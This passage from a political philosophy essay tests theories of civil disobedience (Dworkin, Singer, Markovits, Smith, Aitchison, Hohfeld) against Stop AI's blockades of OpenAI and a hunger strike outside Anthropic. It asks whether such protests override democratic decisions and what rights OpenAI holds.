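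Dworkin also distinguished two strategies. Protesters can try to persuade the majority by making it listen to arguments that it would otherwise ignore. Or they can make a policy more burdensome to maintain, for instance by tying up traffic or stopping an office from working, until the majority gives it up despite still favouring it. If blockades made a missile base so expensive to guard that the government closed it, the protesters would have won without changing anyone's mind about missiles.

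He accepted unlawful protest meant to persuade, even from people who merely thought a policy unwise. He thought protest that made a policy harder to continue could be justified against injustice, because a majority may sometimes be "forced to be just, against its will" (quoted in Markovits). He found such pressure very hard to justify against a policy that was only unwise, since the protesters would be claiming to know the majority's interests better than the majority did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him among the writers behind the complaint that such protest is political "blackmail".

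By this reasoning, Stop AI is in much the same position as the missile protesters. It fears a disaster that would kill supporters and opponents of AI alike, so its main complaint concerns policy. Dworkin would accept a protest that gets people to listen, but not one that makes AI too expensive to build.

Dworkin offered his conclusion as a challenge to people who defended nuclear protest, and the philosopher Richard Norman responded in a 1986 paper, also titled *Civil Disobedience and Nuclear Protest*. Norman complained that philosophers usually reach only vague conclusions about disobedience. He welcomed Dworkin's attempt to judge protests by the kind of conviction involved, without first settling who is right about nuclear weapons, but he rejected the political conclusion. In 1987 Robert Goodin, who wanted everyone affected by a decision to have a say in it, argued that the distinction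 between justice and policy was flimsy and arbitrary. He wanted protesters to be able to act for the common good. The case of AI supports his doubts, because if a company exposes millions of people to a risk of death without asking them, it is hard to say why that is only unwise and not also unjust to those who object.

After the West German parliament voted 286 to 226 for deployment in November 1983, protesters who tried to make the missiles too expensive were also working against a majority decision. OpenAI's critics face no such vote. A blockade that raises the company's costs puts pressure on its managers and investors, whose plans are not majority policy. The blockade may still be unfair to them, but Dworkin objected to protesters coercing their fellow citizens into dropping a policy those citizens had chosen.

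### Asking the majority to think again

A majority can also ignore a question. In *Democracy and disobedience*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1973) generally thought people in a democracy should accept the results of a vote as a fair compromise. But in a chapter that Bedau reprinted in *Civil Disobedience in Focus*, he wrote that a majority may "act, or fail to act" without realising how much is at stake. Disobedience can then be a plea to reconsider. It shows the majority that something it hardly cares about matters enormously to other people, especially if the protesters accept their punishment.

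Ordinary voting doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 residents of a village vote to let lorries use the main street at night because it makes deliveries slightly cheaper, and 40 vote against because they can't sleep. If the 40 sit in the road for a morning and the 60 decide cheaper deliveries aren't worth the trouble, the vote let a mild preference defeat a strong one. If the 60 put up with the disruption, they care more than their neighbours thought. Singer therefore allows protesters to cause modest inconvenience as a test of how strongly the majority feels. He thinks they must stop once the majority has clearly refused to reconsider, and suggests a referendum as one way to find out whether it has.

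Singer's phrase "fail to act" describes Congress's record on frontier AI well. Nobody has held a referendum on it, so protesters can't yet know that the public has refused to reconsider. If Oldham's measure had reached California's ballot and lost, Singer's rule would have given protesters a strong reason to stop, even though some voters vote no when they are unsure.

Blocking OpenAI's office door is a poor way to measure how strongly the public feels, because it inconveniences employees who are already known to want to build AI. The activists who closed the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024 at least inconvenienced ordinary drivers. Protesters who block OpenAI's door to ask for a decision can succeed only through publicity, which makes it harder to explain why a legal protest on the pavement would not be enough.

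Singer's account suits Stop AI better than Rawls's, under which protesters must appeal to principles of justice that their community already accepts. Singer asked why protesters couldn't invite the majority to improve those principles. He also pointed out that people who share a principle often disagree about how it applies. Nearly everyone in the 1960s believed in religious freedom, but not everyone thought Timothy Leary's League for Spiritual Discovery, whose members took LSD to explore spiritual reality, was a religion. Similarly, nearly everyone agrees that companies should not recklessly endanger the public, but people disagree about whether training a frontier model does so. Protesters therefore cannot point to an accepted principle that OpenAI has obviously violated.

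Singer's stopping rule is demanding. Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, observed that people who protest against unjust laws "are not prepared to desist" if the courts eventually disagree with them. Someone who expects human extinction within three years is even less likely to stop after losing a referendum. But if she continues, she can no longer say she is asking for a decision.

The political theorist Guy Aitchison (2018), in *Domination and Disobedience*, objects to Singer from the other direction. He groups Singer with Rawls and other liberals who treat disobedience as a form of speech. In Aitchison's view, they blame injustice on mistakes or oversights and assume the majority will correct it once someone points it out. That can fail when powerful people profit from the injustice and influence the politicians who would have to end it.

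### Questions that politics has not taken up

Markovits starts from the possibility that the public never made a choice, or made it so long ago that it no longer counts. He argues that people who lose a vote should regard the result as partly theirs because they took part in a process in which citizens argued, formed parties and had to deal with one another. This process needs some inertia, since a country that reopened every question every week would never decide anything. Markovits compares this to a person who has chosen a restaurant and stops thinking about the alternatives. If she then finds that it costs far more than she expected, she ought to think again, but she may need a jolt to do so.

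Political inertia sometimes sustains a policy that the public would not approve if it considered the matter, which Markovits calls a democratic deficit. This can happen because a policy has slowly changed beyond recognition, or because voters and their representatives never approved it. Lawful protest cannot always fix the deficit, because the institutions protesters must work through may be the ones keeping the question off the agenda. Markovits thinks disobedience has a stronger case in the United States than in Britain, where laws are easier to change. The veto points that could stop an AI bill with 59 Senate supporters are the kind of institutions he means.

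For Markovits, a minority needs more than a defeat, or a poll showing that most people want something else, to claim a democratic deficit. In the typical case, a position has significant public support, but no major party adopts it, the mainstream press ignores it, and lawful protest makes no difference. His example is the Vietnam War. In March 1967, 65 per cent of Americans told Gallup that the government was not telling them all they should know about the war, and two months later 48 per cent said they had no clear idea what the war was about.

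Markovits also holds that protesters may force the public to reconsider a policy but not to change it. In his view, they can justify their disobedience by the fact that nobody has properly considered the policy. He says Dworkin missed this possibility because Dworkin assumed that people who object to an unwise policy must justify disobedience by arguing that the policy is unwise. The protesters' justification ends when the public takes up the question, even if the public then keeps the policy.

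In the early 1960s, the leaders of the British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament rejected civil disobedience because they thought it undemocratic to force a minority view on the government. In the 1980s they supported it because they believed that governments had made decisions about nuclear weapons undemocratically. Labour adopted the campaign's policy of unilateral disarmament for the 1983 election and lost badly, and the missiles arrived anyway. But the government had to defend its policy in public, which Markovits counts as a success by this standard.

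Frontier AI in February 2025 partly fits this account. Neither main party had proposed to stop companies from building more capable models, and PauseAI's lawful campaigns had not changed that. Companies had gone from small language models to much more powerful ones without any vote. But the press was not ignoring AI, and the claim that it might kill everyone had appeared in newspapers for years. Markovits was also writing about public policies, such as a war or a trade agreement. Applying his theory to OpenAI requires treating the government's decision to leave companies alone as a policy, but Kaufmyn's case was unusual because the government may never have made such a decision.

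By December 2026 it was harder to claim a democratic deficit. Members of Congress had written several bills on frontier AI, two senators had called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and voters had decided dozens of measures on data centres. Nothing suggests that the blockade brought this about. The labs' accidents and their employees' warnings did much more to get lawmakers' attention. On Markovits's theory, a protester who chained the same doors now would have less excuse than Kaufmyn had. She could say that no bill would put a general ban to a vote, but she would also have to show that the ban had significant support and that politicians were refusing to consider it.

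Stop AI's aims don't fit the theory well either. Markovits prefers protests that open up a debate without demanding a particular result, and he defended the anti-globalisation marchers whom others mocked for having no programme. Stop AI has a very specific programme. Under the theory, the group can still use disobedience to get that programme a hearing, but it can't justify carrying on until governments adopt it.

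The political theorist William Smith considers how people discuss an issue as well as whether they vote on it. In *Civil Disobedience and Deliberative Democracy* (2013), he describes "deliberative inertia", in which familiar ways of discussing a subject crowd out others and public debate stops responding to new arguments. Disobedience can bring neglected views back into the debate. In Washington, many politicians discuss AI as a race with China. Speaker Johnson dismissed a moratorium for that reason, and the government called its plan *Winning the Race*. Stopping sounds like losing when the only question is how to win, but a protest may make people ask whether anyone should be racing.

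According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith also accepts private organisations as targets of disobedience, so his theory applies to OpenAI more easily than Markovits's does. But it requires the protest to improve the debate. Passers-by who see a chained door can tell that someone is angry with OpenAI, but the protesters still have to explain why. If news coverage is only about the chain and the arrests, they may have added very little to the argument about AI.

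Political realists think writers like Smith rely too much on rational argument, because people with money or power at stake often change course only when resistance harms their interests. Aitchison shares some of this concern. He notes that Markovits and Smith allow limited coercion to get neglected views heard, but not to obstruct a measure directly. He would allow more if some group holds unchecked power over others that seriously damages their prospects, and if that power also distorts politics so badly that argument cannot correct it.

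Stop AI could argue that Aitchison's first condition is met, because a few companies are making decisions that might end everyone's life. The second is doubtful, because AI companies and investors have not yet made ordinary politics useless. They have spent heavily on elections and lobbying but still lose important votes. They failed to get state AI laws blocked in 2025, and many of the candidates they backed in 2026 lost.

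### Three protests under three kinds of law

These theories differ, but under all of them people may break the law to get a hearing, and forcing a result is a much more serious step. For premise 2, it also matters whether the law contains a decision for protesters to defeat. A protest overrides a decision about AI only if somebody made that decision and the protest defeats it, or would defeat it if the protest succeeded.

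The table applies this to a blockade of a few hours, a blockade meant to end training permanently, and a hunger strike on a public pavement. The three kinds of law are silence, permission that depends on stated duties, and explicit authorisation, where accountable officials have considered and approved a particular project.

| Protest | Silence | Conditional permission | Explicit authorisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
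| Blocking a door for hours | Breaks the trespass law but overrides no decision on AI | No override: the permission and the duties both survive | No override, but a protest against a real decision |
| Blockade to stop training for good | No decision on AI to override, but nullifies the company's protection from trespass | Overrides the decision to let companies build on those terms | Overrides the approval |
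| Hunger strike | No override | No override | No override |

Kaufmyn's sit-in belongs in the top left cell, because OpenAI then had only weak permission to train its models. The same sit-in today would fall under conditional permission because of SB 53, but it still would not override a decision.

Explicit authorisation makes even a short protest harder to defend. Suppose Congress passed the MONITOR Act and officials approved a model after months of tests and hearings. People who blocked the developer's door the next day would be asking those officials to reconsider a decision they had just made. If the protesters left after a few hours, they would not be overriding the approval. But Singer would want to know what the officials had overlooked, and Markovits would probably find no democratic deficit.

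A blockade meant to be permanent is different in kind. Under conditional permission, legislators have said what companies must do before they may build, and the protesters add a condition that no company can meet. They would defeat the legislature's decision even if all its rules stayed in force, because no company would be building anything for the rules to apply to. The repeated barricades that Stop AI has talked about would therefore override the legislature's decision in California now.

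The group's small numbers don't show whether it was trying to override a decision. A man who burns a ballot box is trying to defeat an election even if the winner's lead is too large for the lost ballots to change the result. But a critic has to show what the protesters intended on the day in question, and Kirchner and Kaufmyn described their aims differently.

When a legislature permits something on conditions, protesters might also break the law to enforce those conditions. Suppose a company promises under SB 53 to test a model before using it widely inside the company, then skips the test, and protesters block the door until it runs the test. They are trying to enforce the legislature's terms, so it would be strange to say they are overriding them. But they would still be taking over enforcement, which the law gives to the attorney general, who might know something about the test that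 they don't.

A hunger strike doesn't override anything under any of the three kinds of law. Elliot Callender could not stop a training run by refusing food outside Anthropic. Fasting on a public pavement doesn't normally break a law either, so premise 3 does not apply to it. Yet a fast can put more pressure on a company's leaders than chaining a door shut, because they may fear that somebody will die outside their office. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Gandhi considered hunger strikes coercive, and even violent, but fasts of moral pressure persuasive.

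Objecting to coercion is therefore different from objecting to lawbreaking. A lawful strike by ambulance workers may do more harm than an illegal act of minor vandalism. Aitchison suggests that blocking a road for an hour is an inconvenience, while blocking it for a week is coercion, even though both are illegal. Someone who objects to Stop AI because it pressures OpenAI should also object to some lawful campaigns. If the objection is instead that Stop AI breaks the law, it doesn't apply to a hunger striker, however much pressure he exerts.

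### The protesters' own lack of a mandate

In the table, a permanent blockade overrides no decision on AI if Congress has not made one. This does not entitle a few dozen activists to stop an industry so long as they act before Congress does, though a critic may read it that way and find it absurd. If companies cannot claim public approval merely because no one forbade them to train models, protesters cannot claim it merely because no one authorised the training.

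A permanent stop imposed by a blockade would fail most of the tests that this report applied to the companies. Nobody would have asked voters or their representatives. Whoever turned up at the gates would decide, and the public could not vote them out. Their decision would bind the companies, but a legislature that disagreed could reverse it only by sending in enough police.

Greater numbers would help less than Stop AI hopes. Its target of 3.5 per cent of the population would mean about 12 million Americans. That would be an extraordinary movement, but nearly 330 million other people would not have taken part, and some of them want better medicines or like their chatbots. The research behind the figure concerns campaigns against dictators and foreign rulers, whose subjects often had no fair election to remove them by. It is evidence of how many people a campaign needs to win, but not of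 whether a democracy should let those people decide.

Aitchison defends coercion, but he wants democratic constraints on movements so that they do not become a source of arbitrary power themselves. For example, Stop AI could hold open votes among its members before a blockade, and end the blockade when a legislature agreed to take up the question. That would make the group more accountable to its members, but not to the rest of the country.

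The protesters' best answer is that stopping is easier to reverse than building. If companies stop for a year, the public can still decide to build AGI afterwards, but if companies build it and Stop AI is right about the danger, nobody will be able to decide anything. So a blockade might protect the public's chance to choose, much as a court may order a developer not to demolish a house until it has settled who owns it.

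This is a serious argument for a pause, but it does not support a permanent ban, which would take away the same choice. People with the opposite aim can also use it. A group that believes the United States will lose its freedom for ever if China builds AGI first, for example, might break the law to keep American companies training, perhaps by blocking the inspectors sent to shut down a data centre. A court that halts a demolition listens to both sides and can lift its order, whereas neither group of activists has to listen to the other. When people disagree about which mistake would be irreversible, they need an institution with the authority to decide, and protesters can reasonably demand that it act.

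### What OpenAI's rights protect

If nobody authorised OpenAI to build frontier AI and nobody authorised the protesters to stop it, the company still has rights that other people must respect. No law forbids it to train a model, and the law protects its buildings, its contracts and its employees' safety.

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished liberties from claims in "Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning" (1913). A person has a liberty to do something if she has no duty not to do it. She has a claim if someone else owes her a duty. Two people who see a coin on the pavement are both at liberty to pick it up, and neither wrongs the other by getting there first. But neither may knock the other down to get it, because each has a claim not to be assaulted.

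OpenAI's position under weak permission is similar. It has a liberty to train models, but nobody has a duty to help it, so a rival can buy the chips it wanted, a customer can cancel, and an engineer can resign in protest. Any of them might delay a training run without wronging the company. Kaufmyn did wrong it, because the company had a claim to control its own doorway. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described ordinary duties, such as those not to assault people or trespass on their land, as a protective perimeter around people's liberties. These duties make it hard to stop someone from doing something, even if nobody has a specific duty to let her do it.

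Protesters have a reason not to block OpenAI's doorway even if nobody voted for frontier AI, and the reason is stronger when a blockade traps employees or keeps people from their work. But any business, such as a bakery, has the same claim to its doorway, so this claim doesn't show that the public voted for frontier AI.

The claim also has limits. OpenAI can have a protester removed from its land, but it cannot stop her from asking legislators to ban training. If they pass a ban, the company will keep its property but lose its freedom to train. Kaufmyn's sentence roughly follows this distinction, since she must stay away from the headquarters but may campaign anywhere else for a law that would close it.
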